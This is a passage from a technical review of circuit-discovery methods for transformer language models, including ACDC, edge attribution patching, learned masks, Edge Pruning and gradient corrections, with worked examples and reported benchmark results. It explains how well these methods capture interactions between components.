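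ACDC's results also vary a great deal with the threshold. One test case was a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings (the text that describes a function and its arguments). The model has 1,377 edges and an average logit difference of 0.48 between the right variable name and the wrong ones. At a threshold of $\tau$ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges, and the circuit's logit difference was 0.58. At $\tau$ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges, and the logit difference was −1.7, so on average the circuit gave a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. ACDC has no rule for choosing the threshold, so researchers try a range of values.

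ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads. If the metric is the logit difference, removing one of these heads improves the score, so ACDC deletes its edges at any threshold. Some of the circuits Conmy and colleagues found this way exaggerated the model's behaviour, with logit differences above 15 compared with 4.11 for the full model.

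An obvious fix is to penalise any deviation from the full model's logit difference, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one run of an early version, the subgraph's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Whenever it was above the full model's, ACDC removed components that it would have kept if the difference had been below.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" settled on KL divergence as the least flawed metric, because any departure from the model's output increases it. Even with this metric, ACDC found the negative heads only at very low thresholds. At $\tau$ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some between negative heads, but it also kept several heads that nobody had documented as part of the circuit. These heads may be false positives, or the hand-found circuit may be incomplete.

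### Edge attribution patching

To avoid a separate run for each edge, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied gradient scores to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates how much a metric $L$ would change if one edge carried its corrupted value:

$$\Delta L_{w \to v} = (w_{\text{corr}} - w_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

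The first factor is the change in $w$'s output vector. The second is the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input. Since that input is a plain sum, the gradient is the same for every edge that enters $v$, and a single backward pass computes it for every node. As with neuron scores, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, using dot products between the stored vectors.

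Suppose $w$'s output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, so the change is (−2, 0). If the gradient at $v_1$'s input is (0.3, 0.5), the edge from $w$ to $v_1$ scores −0.6. If the gradient at $v_2$'s input is (−0.1, 0.4), the edge from $w$ to $v_2$ scores 0.2. Corrupting the edge to $v_1$ should lower the logit difference by about 0.6, so this edge supports the right answer, while the edge to $v_2$ works against it. (These signs are the reverse of those in the neuron score.)

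Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over prompt pairs and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages. Taking absolute values helps find components that ACDC tends to miss. On the indirect-object task, edges from Name Mover Heads had mostly negative scores and edges from Negative Name Mover Heads had mostly positive ones, so ranking by absolute value can keep both kinds.

The top $k$ edges by EAP score don't necessarily form a connected circuit. EAP can keep an edge into a node and drop every edge out of that node, which leaves a dead end that ACDC would have removed.

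The number of passes edge attribution patching (EAP) needs doesn't depend on the number of edges. EAP took 21 seconds on 200 prompts, while ACDC took more than five hours on the same prompts. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so Syed and colleagues overstate the contrast a little when they write that its number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

EAP gains this speed by estimating the effect of patching each edge, and the estimates are rough. In the docstring model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27) between EAP's scores and the measured effects of patching. They suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this combination worked better than EAP alone.

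### Why EAP can't use KL divergence

The metric that suits ACDC best gives every edge an EAP score of zero. Let $P$ be the intact model's distribution over next tokens, $Q$ the distribution after an intervention, and $z_t$ the logit that $Q$ assigns to token $t$. The gradient of the divergence is then

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{\partial z_t} = Q(t) - P(t)$$

EAP takes its gradient on the clean run, before any intervention. $Q$ equals $P$ on that run, so the gradient is zero for every token. The backward pass multiplies these zeros by further derivatives, so the gradient is also zero for every component.

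KL divergence is never negative and is exactly zero for the intact model, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. ACDC patches an edge and measures how much the divergence increases. EAP estimates that increase using only the gradient at the intact model, so its estimate is zero.

Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference. The same restriction applies to neuron scores because they also take their gradient on the clean run. Integrated-gradient methods avoid the zero gradient by taking gradients at points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

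### How the two methods differ from neuron scoring

ACDC and EAP normally treat an MLP block as one node, so they can cut the block's connections to other components but can't tell which of its neurons matter. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined an EAP circuit for the indirect-object task that had lost 96.7% of the model's edges but still contained all 12 MLP blocks, and therefore every neuron in them. A neuron mask, by contrast, can remove most of a block's neurons but keeps every connection between those that remain.

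The methods also differ in when they test the circuit. ACDC runs the reduced model throughout the search, so it measures each edge's effect with the earlier deletions already in place. EAP and neuron scoring compute every unit's score in the intact model and run the ablation test only at the end.

An ACDC circuit still needs a separate test, because ACDC measures divergence on the same prompts it uses to choose the edges, and a circuit can fit those prompts better than others. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier studies often tested circuits on the same examples used to find them.

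### Learning all the mask values together

Neither ACDC nor EAP searches for the best combination of edges. Trying every combination is impossible, since even 300 edges have about 10^90 subsets. Learned masks turn the search into a training problem. The researcher freezes the model's weights, attaches an adjustable number to each unit, and trains all the numbers together with gradient descent.

The first difficulty is that gradient descent needs small changes, and a mask made of zeros and ones only allows jumps. Researchers therefore *relax* the mask, which means letting each value $z$ lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The unit passes on a blend of its current and corrupted activations:

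$$h = z\,h_{\text{now}} + (1 - z)\,h_{\text{corr}}$$

A neuron with a current activation of 2.0, a corrupted activation of 0.5 and a mask value of 0.7 passes on 1.55. The current activation, $h_{\text{now}}$, comes from a run in which earlier units are already partly masked, so training accounts for how units affect one another.

If the only aim were to match the full model, training could leave every mask at 1. So the loss also charges for each unit that stays:

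$$\text{loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of units with } z > 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty for each unit kept, which makes the circuit smaller. KL divergence has zero slope at the intact model, so EAP can't use it, but it works here because the penalty pushes the masks away from that point.

A plain count of the surviving units would again change in jumps. The usual remedy is to make each mask value random during training, with a distribution called the *hard concrete*. For each unit, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

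$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

The trainable number is $\log\alpha$, while $\beta$ is usually fixed at about 0.66. The second formula stretches $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so $z$ is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. At $\log\alpha$ = 0, it is 0 on about 17% of draws, 1 on another 17%, and somewhere in between on the rest. At $\log\alpha$ = 4, it is 1 on about 92% of draws. The probability that $z$ is above zero changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$:

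$$\Pr(z > 0) \approx \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.58)$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of surviving units, which gradient descent can reduce.

After training, each mask value has to become 0 or 1. Haider and colleagues keep a unit if $\log\alpha$ is above −1.58, which means its mask is more likely than not to be above zero. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the mask values and find the cutoff that keeps that share of the units. Rounding changes the network, so a good result with the relaxed mask doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

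*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* puts each trainable number through a step function, so the mask values are already zeros and ones during training and need no final rounding. In its models, which were built to be sparse, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution scores at every target loss.

### Subnetwork probing, and circuits that aren't there

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with *subnetwork probing*, an early form of learned mask that Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021 to find parts of a model from which a simple classifier could extract linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, trained the mask to minimise KL divergence, and blended in corrupted activations as well as zeros. Their version masks nodes and keeps every edge between the remaining ones.

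They also scrambled some of a model's weights, which destroyed the behaviour under study, and then searched the scrambled model for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's outputs. No such subgraph should exist, but subnetwork probing still made progress towards one when it replaced activations with zeros, and to some extent when it used corrupted activations. Training a mask can therefore assemble a behaviour from parts that the intact model doesn't use in that way. Haider and colleagues give this as a reason to use corrupted activations, which push the model towards a wrong answer, but the scrambling experiment suggests that using them reduces the problem without removing it.

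### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge its own mask. Each component then receives its own combination of earlier outputs, so the model can no longer use one running sum as the input to all of them. It has to store every component's output separately and add them up again for each component's input, which takes a lot of memory.

With edge masks alone, training often stalled before the circuit became small. Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node, which can switch off all the node's outgoing edges at once. They also replaced the fixed penalty $\lambda$ with a target for the share of edges to remove, and raised the target gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps.

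They compared the three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges. Lower KL divergence is better:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

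Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows because the number of training steps stays the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EAP, since Edge Pruning trains on the measure that the table reports and EAP can't. Still, the test prompts were new to all three methods, and the gap is large.

Edge Pruning also works on bigger models, but it takes a lot of compute. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours to find each circuit in CodeLlama 13B, which has 3.9 million edges. On a task about true-or-false expressions, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model.

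The circuits aren't unique, though. In GPT-2 small, training with 12 different random seeds gave circuits of similar size and quality, but any two shared only around 40% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either.

### Masks on blocks, heads and neurons

Haider and colleagues returned to masking nodes, but at several levels simultaneously. An MLP block has a mask, and so does each neuron inside it. If the block's mask ends up at 0, all its neurons are removed too. Training can therefore remove a whole block at once or remove individual neurons from it. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 masks for this.

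On the indirect-object task, the method removed half of the MLP blocks and 73.6% of the neurons, and the circuit chose the right name 95.8% of the time. On tasks about gendered pronouns and comparing years, it removed about 91% of the neurons. The indirect-object circuit was less faithful than the one from Edge Pruning, with a KL divergence of 0.466 against 0.169. It may be small partly because the method allowed a larger departure from the model.

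Haider and colleagues report that their method took 350 seconds and used 6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. The Edge Pruning time exactly matches the one in Bhaskar and colleagues' table, so the two methods may have been timed on different hardware. Masking nodes saves memory because the model doesn't have to store every component's output separately. This saving let Haider and colleagues find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on a single 40 GB GPU.

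Researchers still have to choose settings when they use training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the threshold, the metric, the sparsity penalty and the data among the choices that affect which circuits a method finds. Haider and colleagues found that performance held steady as they raised the penalty and then fell sharply, at about 0.975 for GPT-2 and 0.85 for Llama 3.2 1B, so a value that is safe for one model can ruin the circuit in another.

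### Attribution first, pruning second

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) aims to combine EAP's speed with Edge Pruning's results. Its method, HAP, first uses EAP with a lenient cutoff to discard the lowest-scoring edges. It then runs Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, with their EAP scores converted into starting values for $\log\alpha$.

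The lenient cutoff is meant to protect components that matter mainly in combination with others. On the indirect-object task, EAP on its own dropped some of the S-Inhibition Heads when the circuit had to be small, although the Name Mover Heads rely on their signal. HAP kept the four that Gu and colleagues looked for. An important edge with a score close to zero could still fall below the cutoff and be removed before pruning.

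In their abstract, Gu and colleagues describe HAP as 46% faster than "baseline algorithms", but this is true only of Edge Pruning, which took 2,921 seconds compared with HAP's 1,579. The other baseline, EAP, took 4 seconds, so HAP was almost 400 times slower. However, HAP's circuit had a logit difference of 3.42, above EAP's 3.13 and close to Edge Pruning's 3.48. These results come from one task in GPT-2 small, and Gu and colleagues had not yet tuned the cutoff that sets how many edges reach the pruning stage.

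## Mathematical analysis of what the scores miss

An attribution score estimates the effect of patching one neuron in an otherwise intact model, but testing a mask means ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. The scores may fail to predict the result because the gradient misstates the effect of patching a single neuron (an *own-effect error*), or because even exact single-neuron effects don't add up to the effect of patching many neurons together (an *interaction*). Several proposed repairs address only own-effect errors.

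### The score as a Taylor approximation

Hold the rest of the computation fixed and treat the metric $m$ as a function of one neuron's activation $h$. Patching changes the activation by $\delta$, its corrupted value minus its clean value. Taylor's theorem gives the resulting fall in the metric:

$$m(h) - m(h+\delta) = \underbrace{-\,m'(h)\,\delta}_{\text{attribution score}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,m''(h)\,\delta^2 \;-\; \cdots$$

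The first term is the paired score, because $-\delta$ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one. The remaining terms are the own-effect error. They vanish if the metric is linear in $h$ and grow with the size of the change and with the curvature $m''$.

With two neurons, another kind of term appears. Up to second order, patching both lowers the metric by

$$s_1 + s_2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}m_{11}\delta_1^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}m_{22}\delta_2^2 \;-\; m_{12}\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

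where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores and the subscripts on $m$ mark second derivatives. The terms with $m_{11}$ and $m_{22}$ are own-effect errors. The term with $m_{12}$ is the interaction, and it depends on how far neuron 2's gradient shifts when neuron 1 changes. Patching one neuron at a time can't reveal it, however exact the measurement, because $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are never both non-zero.

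### Two small functions

Let units $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and suppose the metric is $\min(1, a+b)$. On the clean prompt the sum is 2, well past the cap, so both gradients are 0 and both units score 0. These scores are correct as far as they go. Patching $a$ alone leaves $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so the metric doesn't move, and the same is true of $b$. But patching both takes the metric from 1 to 0. The whole effect is interaction. (This is the OR gate on which ACDC kept only one of two heads, written in another form.)

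Now suppose the metric is $ab$. Each gradient is 1, so each unit scores 1. The scores are again exact, since patching either unit takes the product to 0. Patching both also takes it to 0, so the joint effect is 1. The two scores add up to 2, so the interaction is −1.

The OR case is more harmful to a mask than the product case. Ranking by score puts both units at the bottom, so the mask leaves both out and the behaviour disappears in the ablation test. In the product case both units rank high, and the double counting does little harm unless the cutoff falls between them. If it does, a mask that keeps $a$ but not $b$ gets no contribution from $a$.

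Patching in the opposite direction distinguishes the two cases. If we start from the corrupted run and restore only $a$, the OR metric rises from 0 to 1, while the product stays at 0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends testing in both directions to avoid missing redundant units.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A similar error to the OR case can occur with a single unit, as an own-effect error. If the metric is $\min(1, a)$ and $a$ falls from 2 to 0, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is 0, but the true effect is 1. The metric is *saturated* at the clean value, so small changes in $a$ have no effect but a large drop does.

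Integrated gradients correct this error by averaging the gradient at points between the corrupted and clean values. In this example, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, the correct effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea to edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from $w$ to $v$ as

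$$(w_{\text{corr}} - w_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{j}{n}(z - z')\big)}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the loss. The method runs the model forward and backward on $n$ different blends of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. The blends also give KL divergence a non-zero gradient.

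EAP-IG blends the whole input, so all later activations move at the same time, which changes the scores in the OR case. As $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, their sum reaches the cap halfway. Each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each unit scores 0.5, and the total of 1 matches the joint effect. With only five steps, each would score 0.4. If we instead move one unit at a time and keep the other at 1, the sum never drops below the cap. Each unit then scores 0, because integrating along one unit's own path gives the exact effect of patching that unit.

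The term "integrated gradients" covers two different estimates. Arora and colleagues' formula for neuron scores moves one neuron and keeps the rest fixed. But they report only ten backward passes, far too few to move several hundred thousand neurons separately, so their code presumably moves many neurons at once.

EAP-IG's scores don't always add up to the joint effect. The formula multiplies an average gradient by the total change, which treats every activation as moving in a straight line. The embeddings do, but activations deeper in the model follow curves. EAP-IG also gives the same scores for the product and OR functions, although the product requires both units and OR requires only one. In the product case, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the joint path, so each unit again scores 0.5.

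A straight path can also spend most of its length where nothing happens. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge on the indirect-object task and found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method lets the model choose the route. It starts from the clean activation and takes steps of fixed length in the direction that most quickly brings the output towards its corrupted value:

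$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma_j}\,\big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\big\rVert^2$$

$G(\gamma)$ is the model's output with the activation set to $\gamma$, and $x'$ is the corrupted activation. Dividing by the length of $g_j$ keeps the path moving even where the gradient is tiny, but if the gradient is exactly zero, as in the OR case, the path can't start. The update also doesn't force the path to end at the corrupted activation, yet the score still multiplies the average gradient by the full clean-to-corrupted change, so it loses the guarantee that integrated gradients get from a complete path. As the formulas define it, EAP-GP changes one activation and holds the others fixed, so it addresses saturation in single-unit estimates but does not account for interactions between units.

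### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Attention weights saturate easily. When only one key's attention score (its softmax input) changes, that key's weight is a logistic function of the score. If the logistic input is 5 on the clean prompt and −5 on the corrupted prompt, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007. The slope at 5 is 0.0066, so the gradient estimate for this change of 10 is a fall of only 0.066, about 15 times too small.

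*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by calculating the softmax step exactly. For a patched query or key, the method computes the new attention weights, subtracts the clean weights, and multiplies the difference by the gradient with respect to the attention weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. The method doesn't improve the score of a neuron whose effect passes through a later attention head, because that score still relies on the ordinary gradient through the softmax.

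The analysis also showed that scores can be badly wrong when a unit's effects nearly cancel. A neuron can make the right answer more likely directly, through the residual stream, and less likely indirectly, through a later layer that reads its output. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 20%, at −0.96, the score is 0.04, one fifth of the true total.

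Their remedy, GradDrop, recalculates the scores once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values and divides by $L-1$. Suppose the neuron is in a 12-layer model and the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.04. The result is 1.4 / 11, or about 0.13. This underestimates the true value of 0.2, but it makes the neuron more likely to be shortlisted for exact patching.

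Kramár and colleagues checked three MLP nodes that GradDrop had recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

AtP\* consists of the query-and-key correction and GradDrop, which both target the effect of patching one unit. Kramár and colleagues patch units jointly only after removing the high scorers, when they patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical limit on how large an effect the scores could have missed.

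### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a steadier quantity. Arora and colleagues turned to it because integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models and need several backward passes, while RelP needs one. The forward pass stays the same. On the way back, they apply four rules:

- in $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, treat $\sigma(z)$ as a constant;
- treat the denominator in each normalisation step as a constant;
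- treat attention weights as constants;
- where two quantities multiply, halve the gradient to each (the *half rule*).

A later neuron whose SiLU input is −1.28 is almost exactly at the bottom of the SiLU curve, so the ordinary gradient is about zero and everything upstream gets almost no credit through this neuron. But its output is −0.28, and setting the input to zero would change the output to 0. With $\sigma(-1.28) = 0.218$ held constant, the estimate of the input's contribution to the output is $-1.28 \times 0.218 = -0.28$, which is correct.

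Freezing $\sigma(z)$ means using the output divided by the input as the slope. Doing the same for $\min(1, a+b)$, where the output is 1 and the input is 2, gives a slope of 1/2, so each unit scores 0.5. The half rule gives the same scores on $ab$. RelP thus divides the joint effect among the units, and Arora and colleagues show that the rules preserve the total from layer to layer. However, patching one unit in $ab$ has an effect of 1, which RelP estimates less accurately than the plain gradient does.

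When attention weights are held constant, a unit that matters only because it changes where a later head attends gets no credit for that effect. The S-Inhibition Heads in the indirect-object circuit work this way.

### Second-order correction

If the largest omitted term is the quadratic one, an obvious step is to compute it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the change in the metric as

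$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives for a single component. They never build $H$. They backpropagate once to get the gradient, take its dot product with $\delta$, and backpropagate through the result. This takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass.

Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as a neuron's local curvature, the curvature of its own activation function, which earlier corrections had used. The two were almost uncorrelated ($r$ = 0.04). Correcting scores with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, much worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

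The errors reported here are for the five components with the largest true effects. For attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, a single correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.0%. In Pythia 410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, but with five steps the error fell to 18.0%.

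The clearest example is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) in GPT-2 small. Exact patching ranks it 7th among the heads, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a mask of the top 20 heads by attribution score would leave it out. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning signal, the size of the quadratic term relative to the first-order estimate. For L4H11 it is 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia 410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Computing the signal takes about as much compute as a one-step correction, because both require the same quadratic term, so it is mainly useful for choosing which components to give the multi-step correction.

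The correction reduced errors by 56–67% for MLP neurons measured before the nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after it. The smaller reduction is the most relevant result for neuron masks, because circuit researchers usually define neurons after the nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang attribute it to the metric being nearly linear in those activations. If they are right, first-order scores are already close to exact patching for these neurons, and most possible errors in a mask come from interactions.

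The correction includes the terms with $m_{11}$ and $m_{22}$ but omits the interaction terms with $m_{12}$, because measuring all pairs would, according to Zhang and Wang, take a number of extra passes that grows with the square of the number of components. Both small functions have $m_{11} = m_{22} = 0$ on the clean prompt, so the correction doesn't change their scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses exact patches of some components to correct the scores of the rest. It also estimates isolated effects, and it warns that low error on them doesn't imply a faithful circuit.

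### Interaction-aware backpropagation

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) try to capture joint effects directly in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass at three places where transformers create interactions.

One is the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If we ablate the attention score of the first position, its weight moves to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores changes it. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. It is the OR gate again, and the gradient with respect to an attention score $a_j$ shows why backpropagation misses it:

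$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here $z$ is the output logit, $s_k$ is the weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to that weight. If all the positions with sizeable weights are equally useful, every difference $g_j - g_k$ among them is zero. The positions with different values have hardly any weight, so the sum is close to zero.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the weights. At Edin and colleagues' temperature of 2, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. With more weight on the third position, the gradient is no longer close to zero.

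They tested this on cases of self-repair in several models. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone, and the adjusted gradient tracked the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient. Every input met their criteria for self-repair. But the test involved pairs of attention scores, which is very different from ablating most of a model's neurons together.

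Another change is to hold the normalisation factor constant, as RelP does. When a component disappears from the residual stream, normalisation scales up the rest, which hides part of the loss.

The last change halves gradients at multiplications. Edin and colleagues motivate it with an input $X = 3$ that feeds both a query $4X = 12$ and a key $5X = 15$. Setting $X$ to zero removes their entire product of 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, so halving gives the right answer. This is an own-effect error, because the same unit feeds both factors. If separate units feed the two factors, as in $ab$, the single-unit scores are already exact, and halving them splits the joint effect between the two units. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

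The two small functions summarise how the methods differ. The first two rows give true effects, and the others give the score of each unit:

| | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of patching one unit | 0 | 1 |
| True effect of patching both | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient score | 0 | 1 |
| Second-order correction | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one unit at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both together (EAP-IG) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
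| RelP's rules | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GIM | 0 | 0.5 |

GIM scores 0 on the OR case because it has no special rule for saturation outside the softmax. AtP\* and EAP-GP belong with the single-unit methods.

EAP-IG, RelP and GIM all partly account for joint effects, but none predicts the effect of ablating everything outside a particular mask. EAP-IG, for example, averages over states in which every unit is equally far from its clean value. The ablation test puts the model in a different state, with the mask's neurons active and all others overwritten.

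### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers have long called the OR problem *overdetermination*. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken with one rock missing, so a test that removes one cause at a time identifies neither rock as a cause.

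Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have had the same effect if hers had not. The Backup Name Mover Heads are an example of preemption. Preemption is easier to uncover because removing the active cause exposes the backup, whereas with overdetermination it is not obvious which cause to remove first.

In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles often have additive effects, in which case each one is still detectable. The attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues later reported seems to fit the definition of simultaneous overdetermination, although it concerns attention scores and not whole neurons.

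### How large the interactions are

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching any set $C$ splits exactly into single effects and interactions:

$$\text{joint effect of } C \;=\; \sum_{k \in C} E_k \;+\; \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

$E_k$ is the exact effect of patching unit $k$ alone, and $I(T)$ is the interaction specific to the group $T$. The difficulty is the number of groups, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million.

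They measured only two groups, the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small. To ablate a group, they replaced its activations with values from prompts with three unrelated names. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all the heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, so the interaction is −2.52. The heads outside the circuit therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A score computed in the intact model can reflect only the increase.

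Their results for the backup heads are mixed. The effect of one of them, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Mover Heads were removed, as expected of a backup. But three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect with or without them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a stronger pattern in the same model, with large interactions between the main and backup Name Movers. Ablating the three main ones together reduced the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, close to the 0.30 sum of their separate effects. Adding the backups to the set made the effects strongly non-additive, while the effects in a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Interactions thus seem to concentrate among units that work on the same task, which are the ones a mask is supposed to contain.

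Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that a component's interaction with the rest of the model is at most the product of how far the component's activation moves between prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and the curvature downstream. Very similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions. To test this, they ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one from the clean run, and again by the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run. On subject-verb agreement, where one word changes from singular to plural, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names.

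However, choosing similar prompts has a drawback. With swapped names, ranking by removal effect would leave all four Induction Heads out of the top 26, because their contribution comes almost entirely from interactions that the swap suppresses.

The correlation was also low, at 0.513, on the Greater-Than task, where the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in one important MLP block. Each neuron made some end years more likely and others less likely, but none computed "greater than" by itself. The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly computed it, and larger groups did so more sharply.

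The neurons in that block combine by addition, so they don't interact in the logits, but the metric can still create an interaction. The usual metric for this task is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, and probabilities saturate. As a simplified example, suppose two neurons each add 3 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, and nothing else favours either answer. Removing one neuron lowers the right answer's probability from 0.998 to 0.953, a loss of 0.045. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, a loss of 0.498, which is more than five times the sum of the single losses. The logit difference would fall by 3 when either neuron is removed and by 6 when both are.

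Interactions are much rarer in the artificial models that researchers often use to check circuit-finding methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from short programs. These transformers keep each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream. In 99 of them, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model was essentially zero for every component and input pair tested, so a method that ignores interactions loses almost nothing on those models.

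## Tests against known circuits and shared benchmarks

The most direct test of a circuit-finding method is to run it on a model whose circuit is already known. Nearly all known circuits are described in terms of attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, so most of the results here concern these components. There are only a few tests on individual neurons, and they are recent.

### Where the answer keys come from

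One source of known circuits is Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models. The first outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. An MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The second model reverses a list. The compiler assigns each step to a component, so the correct circuit is known exactly. But compiled models are very different from language models, partly because their units hardly interact.

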